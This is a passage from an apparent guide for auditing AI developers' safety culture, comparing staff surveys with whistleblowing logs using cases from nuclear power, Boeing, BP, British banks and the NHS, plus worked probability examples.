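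When the regulator approved the restart, it also ordered independent assessments in the years that followed. For 2006, the plant hired SYNERGY Consulting Services and sent the regulator both its report and an action plan (Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station's *Submittal of the 2006 Organizational Safety Culture, including Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2007)). This arrangement is stronger than a single survey before a restart, because managers know that someone will check again after the pressure has eased.

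The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC* compares Davis-Besse's survey results with those from a staff survey at its regulator, the NRC. At Davis-Besse, 21% of staff rejected the statement that management did not tolerate retaliation. At the NRC, 18% thought that raising a concern would harm their careers. The questions differed, so the three-point gap means little. The group's main complaint was that the NRC made plant owners correct their problems but did not hold itself to the same standard.

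The NRC's current policy statement on safety culture lists nine traits of a healthy culture, including an environment for raising concerns, but the statement is not a regulation (NRC). Surveys have a small role in the agency's instructions for inspections prompted by poor performance. Inspectors collect any assessments of the plant's safety culture from the past five years, whether the owner or an outsider did them, and two specialists also observe people at work in a structured way (NRC). Five years of results let inspectors see whether the same department keeps giving the same warning, and watching people work gives them evidence that does not depend on what employees are willing to write.

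### Boeing's own surveys and its unions' surveys

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A 2020 law required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint experts to review safety culture and management at companies to which it delegates some of its work on large passenger aircraft. Boeing has more than 1,000 employees who approve designs, witness tests or inspect products on the FAA's behalf. They must act independently of Boeing, even though Boeing pays them. An AI developer's internal evaluators face a similar conflict when their findings could delay a release.

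The experts began work in March 2023 and published the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024. They used seven existing surveys and did not run their own. Boeing, a machinists' union, and a union of engineers and technical staff had conducted these surveys. The experts also read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. They interviewed people ranging from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board, as well as FAA staff.

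The union surveys gave the panel a source that management did not control. Unions have their own interests, since poor results can help them in a dispute with the company. But neither side's interests are likely to explain a problem that appears in both union and company surveys. If the surveys disagree, an investigator has to find out whether the questions, the respondents or the fear of being traced caused the difference.

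The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees showed no knowledge in interviews of the company's efforts to improve that culture or of their purpose, and the union surveys supported this finding. Interviewees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had adopted the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little attention to seeking or listening.

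A survey can show that employees are afraid, but investigators have to read the personnel procedures to find out how managers could punish them. Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who work on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder for managers to interfere with them. But the panel found from documents and interviews that managers could still retaliate through salary decisions and the ranking that determines whom the company lays off in a downturn.

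It is hard to tell how much the surveys contributed. The panel sorted answers into positive and negative, and describes its analysis as mainly qualitative. Its description of the method gives no response rates or scores for the seven surveys. Confidentiality agreements also prevented the panel from publishing Boeing's proprietary information. The panel's conclusions may be right, but outsiders cannot recalculate them, whereas they can partly recalculate BP's results.

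The interviews had a weakness too, because some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members had the impression that employees saw the exercise as an audit. A legal briefing may only explain people's rights, but an auditor of an AI developer should ask to see any instructions staff receive before an interview, as well as any messages they receive about a survey.

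In January 2024, while the experts were finishing their work, a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators said in a preliminary report that bolts meant to hold it in place were missing (Fortune, 2024). When the experts' report appeared the following month, Boeing said it had taken important steps on safety culture but had more work to do. The experts had not investigated the accident, and their report does not show that fear of speaking up caused it.

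The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) contains 53 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. One was that Boeing should run regular safety culture surveys, led by its own leadership, and track each corrective action until it is complete. Another was that Boeing should measure awareness of its safety culture efforts, paying particular attention to differences between sites. Leadership involvement makes action on the results more likely. But it also gives control of the survey to people whose performance the results may reflect on, so a survey run this way at an AI developer would need the safeguards on questions, timing and raw responses described earlier.

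### A yearly survey for British banks

Banks set up Britain's Banking Standards Board in 2015, after the financial crisis and a series of scandals, to help raise standards across the sector. Membership was voluntary, and members paid for its work. From 2016, it asked staff at member firms the same questions each year, on topics such as honesty, openness and whether people felt able to raise concerns. Tens of thousands of people answered in a typical year.

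The board gave each firm its own results and a comparison with the other firms, but published only combined figures for the whole membership. Firms therefore had the benchmark that BP's panel lacked, and did not have to wait for an accident to get it. Keeping each firm's results confidential probably made firms more willing to take part and gave them less reason to coach their staff, but it also allowed a firm with frightened employees to keep that from the public.

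The board renamed itself the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021 and closed in 2023. It was a voluntary scheme, and such schemes last only as long as enough members want to pay for them. AI developers could set up a similar survey, which would give them a shared questionnaire and a basis for comparison. An auditor would need each developer's consent to see its results, and preferably a commitment to take part for several years, since a company could otherwise leave after its first bad score.

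### Good scores alongside serious problems

In BP's survey, 87% of employees in the relevant jobs at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, said that the culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. Yet in March 2006, two months before the survey, the panel's technical consultants had found what they considered an imminent hazard there. The refinery used rupture disks, thin plates that burst to release dangerous pressure. Pressure had built up between several of the disks and the valves behind them, and this buildup can stop a disk from bursting when it should.

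Operators' quarterly logs for the previous two years showed higher pressure than intended at seven of the eight disks on one tower. BP corrected the problem quickly once the consultants told the refinery's managers. The employees who said they could raise concerns may have been sincere, but that did not help if nobody recognised the readings as dangerous or followed them up. Staff at an AI developer could likewise feel free to raise concerns while a worrying test result goes unread in a log.

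Cherry Point, in Washington State, had the best scores of the five refineries, and the panel confirmed in interviews that people there trusted each other. But the panel also warned of overconfidence. Staff were so sure they knew what was best for their refinery that they were sometimes hostile to outside programmes, including ones meant to reduce the risk of major accidents. Answers to some of the more specific survey questions were also less reassuring. Among maintenance technicians, 88% said the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, but only 49% disagreed that process safety came second to production in their work group.

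A good result on the wrong measure can be worse than no result because it can give false reassurance. Before the Texas City explosion, BP had reduced its worker injury rate and took this as a sign that its refineries were managing process hazards well. But a low rate of falls and vehicle accidents does not show that a pressure vessel is safe. A high score for general staff morale could mislead an AI developer in the same way.

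Regulators can also be falsely reassured. GAO (2004) found that the NRC had not accurately assessed safety at Davis-Besse. An auditor who compares good survey results with a regulator's favourable view should therefore check whether the regulator examined the same problem or relied on the company's account.

None of these cases clearly shows a high score on speaking up followed by a disaster. That may be partly because investigators usually arrive after a disaster, and an accident changes how employees feel and what they are willing to say. At Texas City, BP had shut the whole refinery for months and inspected its equipment before the panel surveyed staff, and managers there said the culture was already improving. The results therefore cannot show how staff would have answered before the explosion.

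Even a useful survey would often give a good score to a site that later fails. Suppose 20 of 100 plants score badly. Over the next five years, four of those 20 have a serious accident, and so do six of the 80 with good scores. The accident rate is 20% among the low scorers and 7.5% among the others, so the score does help predict accidents. But six of the ten accidents happen at plants with good scores, because there are four times as many of those plants. An auditor who skipped other checks at plants with good scores would miss most of the plants that later have accidents.

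### Scores and performance across an industry

To learn whether sites with low scores are less safe, researchers have to include sites where nothing has gone wrong. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) did this for American nuclear power in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had surveyed nearly 3,000 employees in 2010 at more than 60 sites, almost every nuclear power site in the country. The researchers compared each site's scores with measures of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the NRC's findings.

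Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on some of these measures in the same period. The relationships with later performance were weaker, so the study gives less support for using a survey as an early warning. It is still better evidence than a collection of accident reports, because it covers both good and bad performers and much of the performance data came from sources other than the survey respondents.

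The correlations were modest, and about 60 sites are too few to measure them precisely. With 60 sites, a correlation must reach about .25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .05 to .52, and the survey score would account for only 9% of the variation between sites. Researchers who compare several survey scales with several performance measures also run many tests, and about two of every 40 unrelated pairs would look significant by chance.

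The study does not show that a better culture makes plants safer, although it may. Employees may think less of their plant's culture after an unplanned shutdown or a critical inspection, so safety problems could be causing the low ratings. A third factor, such as an owner with too little money for maintenance or training, could also affect both culture and safety. Accidents at American nuclear plants are so rare that researchers have to measure safety by lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, and a plant can have few of these while a serious fault grows unnoticed.

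A stronger study would survey the same sites several times and test whether a fall in the score comes before a fall in performance, after allowing for each site's earlier record. There are too few AI developers to do this at company level, but researchers could compare teams if several developers asked the same questions and let someone independent check a sample of each team's safety tests. Until then, an auditor can use a poor score as a reason to inspect a team's work more closely, but has no comparable evidence for inspecting a team less because its score is good.

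## How is a survey read together with reporting records?

If a developer's hotline received four reports last year, the company may have had few problems, or its staff may have been afraid to report them. A rise in reports is no easier to interpret, because more may be going wrong or staff may have become more willing to speak up. The better-led units in Edmondson's hospital study recorded more errors, probably because their staff hid fewer of them.

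A survey helps because it reaches people who reported nothing. Reading it alongside the records is a form of triangulation, testing one conclusion against several kinds of evidence whose errors have different causes. For example, fear can inflate a survey score, but it doesn't change the running time a computer logged for a safety test.

### Four combinations of comfort and reporting

Staff may be comfortable or uncomfortable raising concerns, and the reporting channel may receive many reports or few. Each of the four combinations has both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

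| Survey | Reports | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | Many | Staff raise problems early and the company fixes them | The company has many problems, or the same ones keep returning | Case files: how many reports concern the same matter, and what changed |
| Comfortable | Few | Little goes wrong, or managers settle concerns informally | Frightened staff gave safe answers, or nobody notices problems | A sample of safety-test logs: had anyone raised the departures from plan? |
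| Uncomfortable | Many | Staff distrust their managers but trust the channel | Problems are so serious that people report them despite their fear | Interviews with people who reported, and what happened to them afterwards |
| Uncomfortable | Few | Staff remember a bad manager who has left, and little has gone wrong since | Fear or resignation keeps concerns out of the channel | Private interviews, exit data and test logs |

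Fear can produce both high comfort scores and few reports, the combination a company will most want to present as a success. An engineer who thinks her manager can trace her survey answers may say she is comfortable raising concerns and also avoid the hotline. The best next step is to compare test logs with test plans, which doesn't depend on what she is willing to say. Suppose the auditor checks twenty safety tests and finds eight unexplained departures from the plans. If staff had raised seven of the eight, perhaps in team meetings, it becomes much more likely that they really are comfortable raising concerns. If they had raised none, the auditor can ask the people who ran those tests whether they noticed the departures.

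When there are many reports and employees say they are uncomfortable raising concerns, the survey score may be low because colleagues saw what happened to the people who reported. The order of events can help show whether this is the cause. If a team's score fell in the year after two of its members used the hotline, the auditor should find out whether those two still work there and whether they kept their projects.

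If employees say they are uncomfortable raising concerns and few concerns are reported, exit data are especially useful. The auditor can check whether the testing team loses people faster than other teams do, and whether those who left describe concerns that were never recorded.

Nobody has established how many reports an AI developer should expect, so the auditor has to compare a team's reports per hundred staff with the same team's rate in earlier years. Company totals, like averages, can mislead. Thirty reports from 1,000 people might look healthy even if none came from the forty who run dangerous-capability tests.

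### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. Their data covered nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies and came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal reporting systems. This result would be expected if reports help managers fix problems early, rather than mainly reflecting how much is wrong.

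The relationship was modest in an earlier version of the study, which the two professors summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal system, measured partly by the number of reports, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

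Good management could explain these associations. A well-run company might promote its hotline and also break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves may have prevented little. In the earlier version, companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use their systems actively. The sample also included only one provider's customers.

More than half of the reports in the study (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the reporting systems. An AI developer's total could likewise consist mostly of personnel complaints, so the auditor should count reports about model risks and the safety framework separately. The study gives an auditor good reason not to penalise a company for receiving many reports, but an auditor can't tell from an average across 1,000 companies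 why a particular company received few.

### Survey answers and guardian cases in the NHS

The NHS in England publishes both kinds of evidence. Since 2016, its organisations have had Freedom to Speak Up guardians, with whom staff can raise any concern in confidence. The table shows survey results from the NHS Staff Survey's *National results briefing* (2026) alongside guardian cases from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). The survey takes place each autumn, and the case figures cover the twelve months from April of the same year.

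| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Confident that the organisation would address it | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Feel safe speaking up about anything | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Confident that the organisation would address that | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
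| Cases brought to guardians | 20,362 | 25,209 | 32,167 | 38,158 | 37,770 |
| Share of cases raised anonymously | 10.4% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Would speak up again (of those giving feedback) | 85.3% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 75.9% |

The survey team re-weights earlier years, so these figures can differ by one or two tenths of a percentage point from those published at the time, such as 71.5% for 2024.

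All four survey answers reached a five-year low in 2025, yet guardians received 85% more cases than in 2021. Someone who saw only one of these sources might have taken the cases as a sign that staff were becoming bolder, or expected fewer reports because of the survey.

Part of the rise in cases has little to do with how staff feel. The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, counted just over 1,000 of them when it analysed the 2022 survey and more than 1,500 by 2026. Trusts, the NHS bodies that run hospitals and other services, were also appointing more full-time guardians. Organisations other than trusts, which the survey percentages don't cover, accounted for 4,161 cases in the latest year, up from 1,169 four years earlier. But cases at trusts alone rose by 77%, so wider coverage isn't the main explanation.

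The remaining growth could mean that staff know the guardians better, that more is going wrong, or that people turn to a guardian after their manager has done nothing. Most of the growth came from cases that didn't involve patient safety. Cases involving patient safety or quality rose by 72% between 2021/22 and 2025/26, to 6,618, but their share of all cases fell from 32% in 2017/18 to 17.5% in 2025/26. Staff more often raised concerns about colleagues' behaviour or their own wellbeing.

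Officials have tended to interpret the counts favourably whether they rose or levelled off. The foreword to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) treated an 18.6% rise in cases as a sign of the network's growing value. When the count levelled off in the first half of the next year, the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) said this suggested "a continued willingness among workers to raise concerns". It also treated the 74.1% who would speak up again as a sign of sustained confidence, although the figure had been 79.6% the year before. The count can't serve as a test if both a rise and a standstill are treated as good news, so an auditor should write down which result would be bad news before looking at the data.

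The fall in that last figure also needs careful interpretation. Only 10,387 people gave feedback in 2025/26, compared with 37,770 cases. The share answering "no" fell from 3.1% to 2.8%, while "I don't know" rose from 9.3% to 14.3%. The office introduced a new records system in April 2025, so one possible explanation is that guardians changed how they entered missing answers.

The survey itself also contains a sign that willingness to report and confidence in the organisation can diverge. Among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share saying that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.9% in 2021 to 54.9% in 2025. People may report more because they face incidents they can't ignore, even while they expect less from the organisation.

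National totals can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare trusts on their cases per hundred staff, their survey answers and a sample of their case files. If cases rose most where confidence in managers fell most, that would support the idea that guardians were picking up concerns managers had ignored.

### Fear and futility

The four NHS questions cover two reasons for silence. The National Guardian's Office classed the questions about feeling secure or safe under fear of detriment, and those about the organisation's response under futility, the belief that nothing will happen. An engineer might not report the shortened test because she worries about her next promotion, or because she expects her manager to thank her and release the model anyway.

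Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation may help an engineer who is afraid to raise concerns, but they do nothing for one who expects the company to take no action. That engineer needs to see the company investigate a concern and explain what it decided.

In the 2025 survey, 71.1% of staff said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice, but only 55.5% expected action. At least 15.6% therefore felt secure without expecting action, and the share could be larger because some people may expect action but still be afraid to speak up. The final annual report calls this difference a widening "action gap". The gap did widen from 14.7 points in 2024, but it was 15.7 points in 2021, so it hardly changed over five years. The report also says 61.5% felt safe raising any concern in 2025, while the survey's own briefing gives 60.3%. The higher figure matches the 2022 result,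 so someone may have copied the wrong year. An auditor should take survey results from the original tables, even when the summary comes from a public body with no obvious reason to distort them.

Staff may also think reporting is futile because nobody tells them what happened afterwards. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, points out that 67.3% of staff in the 2025 survey said their organisation acts to stop reported errors from happening again, while 39% did not agree that they receive feedback about the changes. Some organisations could therefore make reporting seem less futile by telling staff about action they have already taken.

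Fear of speaking up and a belief that it is futile should produce different patterns in reporting records. Fear would tend to raise the share of anonymous reports and lead people to bypass their own managers. Futility would produce repeated reports of the same problem, cases closed without a reply, and people who reported once but would not do so again. The share of anonymous guardian cases has risen since 2022/23, which fits growing fear, but it was even higher (17.7%) in 2017/18, when far fewer people used the guardians. These patterns can help an auditor choose whom to interview, but they are too ambiguous to establish whether fear or futility is the cause.

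### When the channel changes hands

The NHS figures will be harder to compare from now on. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended that healthcare providers take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office, with NHS England handling the national work. The government agreed to close the office at the end of June 2026, according to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), and NHS England now collects the case data under guidance it published in July. The guardians remain because their role stays in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27.

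The Health Service Journal (2026) reported warnings from experts that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. A fall in cases next year could reflect that effect, but it could also result from changes in recording rules or from fewer organisations submitting data. If the survey's questions stay the same, a fall in cases alongside a sharp drop in the share of staff who feel safe speaking up would fit the warning better than a fall in cases alone.

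Moving a hotline from an outside provider to the AI developer's own legal department also makes reports hard to compare across years. The auditor should ask when the developer last changed who runs the channel, what counts as a report, or which software holds the log, and should avoid comparing years before and after such a change. If possible, the developer should run the old and new systems side by side for a few months.

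### From ninety concerns to six log entries

An auditor can also compare the survey with the log directly. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which surveyed 1,000 staff and received 600 answers, asked what people had done about their concerns in the past year. Of the 600 respondents, 90 had a serious safety concern, and 60 of those raised it with someone who could act. Twenty of the 60 used the formal channel, but the channel's log contains only six reports for the year.

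| Step | Innocent explanations | Troubling explanations | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 had a concern, 60 raised it | A colleague had already raised it, or the person looked into it and found nothing wrong | Fear, or the belief that nothing would happen | The reasons people gave in the survey |
| 60 raised it, 20 used the channel | A manager fixed the problem the same day | Staff don't know or trust the channel, or managers tell them to keep concerns in the team | Questions about awareness, and a sample of concerns that managers handled |
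| 20 used the channel, 6 are in the log | Several people reported the same matter, or the company filed some reports as personnel complaints | Someone discards reports, talks people out of them or removed entries before the audit | The hotline provider's own count, gaps in case numbers and a test report |

The 90 concerns may describe far fewer problems, since 30 people could have noticed the same shortened test. For the same reason, six log entries could cover the reports of all 20 people. But if each person reported a separate matter, the log contains at most 30% of what respondents say they reported. The share could be lower, because the log covers all 1,000 employees and some of the six entries may come from the 400 who didn't answer the survey.

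If the survey and the log disagree, the auditor should check that they cover the same events before suspecting anyone. The survey's "past year" may run from October to October while the log follows the calendar year, and people tend to remember older events as more recent than they were. Logs also change after the first extract. For example, the National Guardian's Office first reported 9,587 cases for July to September 2025 and later 9,605. The company should therefore record when it produced the log and hand over any later additions.

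The 40 people who raised a concern outside the channel are easy to overlook. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, makes this point about the NHS, where boards receive reports from guardians but many staff take concerns straight to a manager or director. It is unclear how those concerns are recorded. A manager at an AI developer may be right to settle a concern informally, but if ten managers each hear one concern about hurried tests, nobody may realise that they have the same problem. The auditor could ask a sample of managers what concerns they heard in the past year and compare their answers with the survey.

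The most useful evidence about the gap between 20 and six comes from outside the department that keeps the log. If an outside firm runs the hotline, its system should show how many messages arrived. Missing numbers in the case sequence would suggest that someone deleted entries, although software sometimes skips numbers for harmless reasons. If a board member agrees, the auditor could also send a realistic test report through the channel and check whether it appears in the log.

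The auditor should compare totals and never try to match a person's survey answers with a log entry. With only six reports, the month and subject of a report could be enough to identify someone, which would break the promise of confidentiality that the survey depended on. A safer way to trace missing reports is to end the questionnaire with the auditor's contact details, for anyone who used the channel and heard nothing back.

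### What an AI developer's log could contain

Anthropic's published policy on noncompliance, with its commitments on anonymity, retaliation and reports about the responsible officer, suggests what such a log might contain. An auditor could check those commitments only if each entry recorded:

- the date, the route by which the report arrived and whether the reporter gave a name
- the requirement of the framework that someone may have breached
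- who received the report, and whether it concerned that person
- what the investigator examined and decided, and when
- whether the reporter received an answer
- the result of a later check for retaliation, perhaps after six months

Reports about the responsible officer should go to the board, so they may appear in a separate log. An auditor who obtains only the officer's log would miss these reports, which are the ones the officer has most reason to interfere with. The auditor should request the board's records directly from the board, not through the officer.

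The policy may also not cover every serious safety concern. An engineer may think that a dangerous-capability test was poor even though it met every written requirement, and her concern may not count as noncompliance. Suppose that nine of the 20 respondents who used a formal channel raised such concerns and two others reported the officer. The officer's log should then contain nine reports, not 20, and the unexplained gap shrinks from 14 to three. A survey meant to be compared with this log should therefore ask separately about breaches of the framework and about other safety concerns.

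Anonymous reports make both over-counting and under-counting likely. One worried person might write three times, or three people might send similar messages that the officer merges into a single case. If the system gives each reporter a code for further messages, the officer can ask whether they have written before without learning who they are. The code also allows the later check for retaliation, which is otherwise impossible when nobody knows who the reporter is.

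A log with six complete entries is better evidence than one with sixty entries that give only dates and the word "closed". The auditor can follow a complete entry from the report to the test it concerned, check whether the company reran the test, and compare the dates with the model's release date. If every investigation ended after the release, staff might reasonably conclude that reporting is futile, even when the officer replied promptly.

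### How far a result should move an auditor

In this example, a company is healthy if its staff raise serious concerns and it acts on them. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a developer is as likely to be healthy as not. Suppose also that 90% of healthy companies get a good survey score, and that 60% of unhealthy ones do too, because frightened staff give safe answers. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

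Out of 200 companies, half of them healthy, 90 healthy and 60 unhealthy ones would get a good score. A good score therefore raises the probability that a company is healthy only from 50% to 60% (90 of 150). Bad scores would go to 10 healthy and 40 unhealthy companies, so a bad score lowers the probability to 20% (10 of 50). That changes the auditor's estimate by 30 percentage points, three times as much as a good score does.

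The conclusion also depends on what the auditor thought beforehand.

| Probability of a healthy company before the survey | After a good score | After a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% |

The most important figure is the 60% of unhealthy companies that score well. If better anonymity and an independent surveyor reduced it to 30%, a good score would raise the probability that a company is healthy from 50% to 75%. If managers coached their staff so well that 90% of unhealthy companies scored well, the same rate as healthy ones, the auditor would learn nothing from either a good or a bad score. The calculation doesn't provide these rates, but to use it, an auditor who relies on a good score has to state how often an unhealthy company would also score well.

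A second reassuring source should help, but often less than it appears to. Suppose the auditor also interviews staff, and the interviews look reassuring at 90% of healthy companies and 60% of unhealthy ones. If the errors in the two sources were unrelated, both sources would look reassuring at 81 of the 100 healthy companies and 36 of the 100 unhealthy ones. The probability that a company with two reassuring results is healthy would then rise to 81 in 117, or 69%.

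But the same fear can affect both the survey and the interviews. Suppose staff at 50 of the 100 unhealthy companies are so afraid that they reassure everyone who asks. At the other 50, the survey and the interviews each look good one time in five, independently. Each source still looks good at 60 of the unhealthy companies, but both now look good at 52, made up of the first 50 plus two of the others. The probability that a company is healthy when both look good is then 81 in 133, or 61%, so the interviews add almost nothing to the 60% from the survey alone.

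Outside ratings may also overlap with a survey. The National Guardian's Office found in its analysis of the 2022 results that trusts with better speaking-up scores were more likely to have good ratings from the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, although the link was weaker for ambulance trusts. But the same analysis mentions trusts that the regulator had downgraded partly because of a poor speak-up culture. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because inspectors and the survey team heard from the same staff about the same thing.

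Automatic computer records are less exposed to this problem. Suppose a sample of test logs looks sound at 80% of healthy companies and 30% of unhealthy ones, whatever their survey scores. After a good survey score, sound logs would raise the probability that a company is healthy from 60% to 80%. These rates are also assumed. Logs can contain errors too, since staff who are told to hide a shortened test may write a misleading summary of it, so the auditor should prefer the machine's start and finish times to anyone's description of the run.

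### Wording the finding

An auditor who has done all this can still lose the benefit in one careless sentence. For the developer with 1,000 staff, an overstated finding would be:

> Staff feel safe raising safety concerns, and the low number of reports confirms that the company has few problems.

The survey shows only what respondents said, and the low count fits fear as well as it fits safety. A justified finding would be:

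> Of 1,000 employees invited, 600 answered, and 480 of them said they were comfortable raising concerns. Ninety said they had a serious safety concern in the past year, and 20 of them said they had reported it through the formal channel. The channel's log contains six reports for the same period. The company has not explained the difference, so the auditor cannot conclude that the log is complete.

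An auditor can just as easily overstate a bad result. Writing that "the company suppressed 14 safety reports" would be unfair, because several people may have reported the same problem or used another channel. The auditor could write that the log may be missing up to 14 reports and list the remaining checks. If the hotline provider's records later show 20 separate messages, the auditor could make a much stronger statement, but would still need evidence of who removed the missing messages and why.

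Reassuring findings should name the evidence that fear could not easily have distorted. For example:

> The auditor found eight unexplained departures from plan in the logs of 20 safety tests. Staff had raised seven of them before release, and the company had investigated all seven. In private interviews, current and former testers gave no indication that anyone had suffered for raising them.

This finding covers twenty tests and the people who ran them, but it does not explain the eighth departure. The auditor should have asked about that departure before the reader had to, and the next sentence of the report should give the answer.
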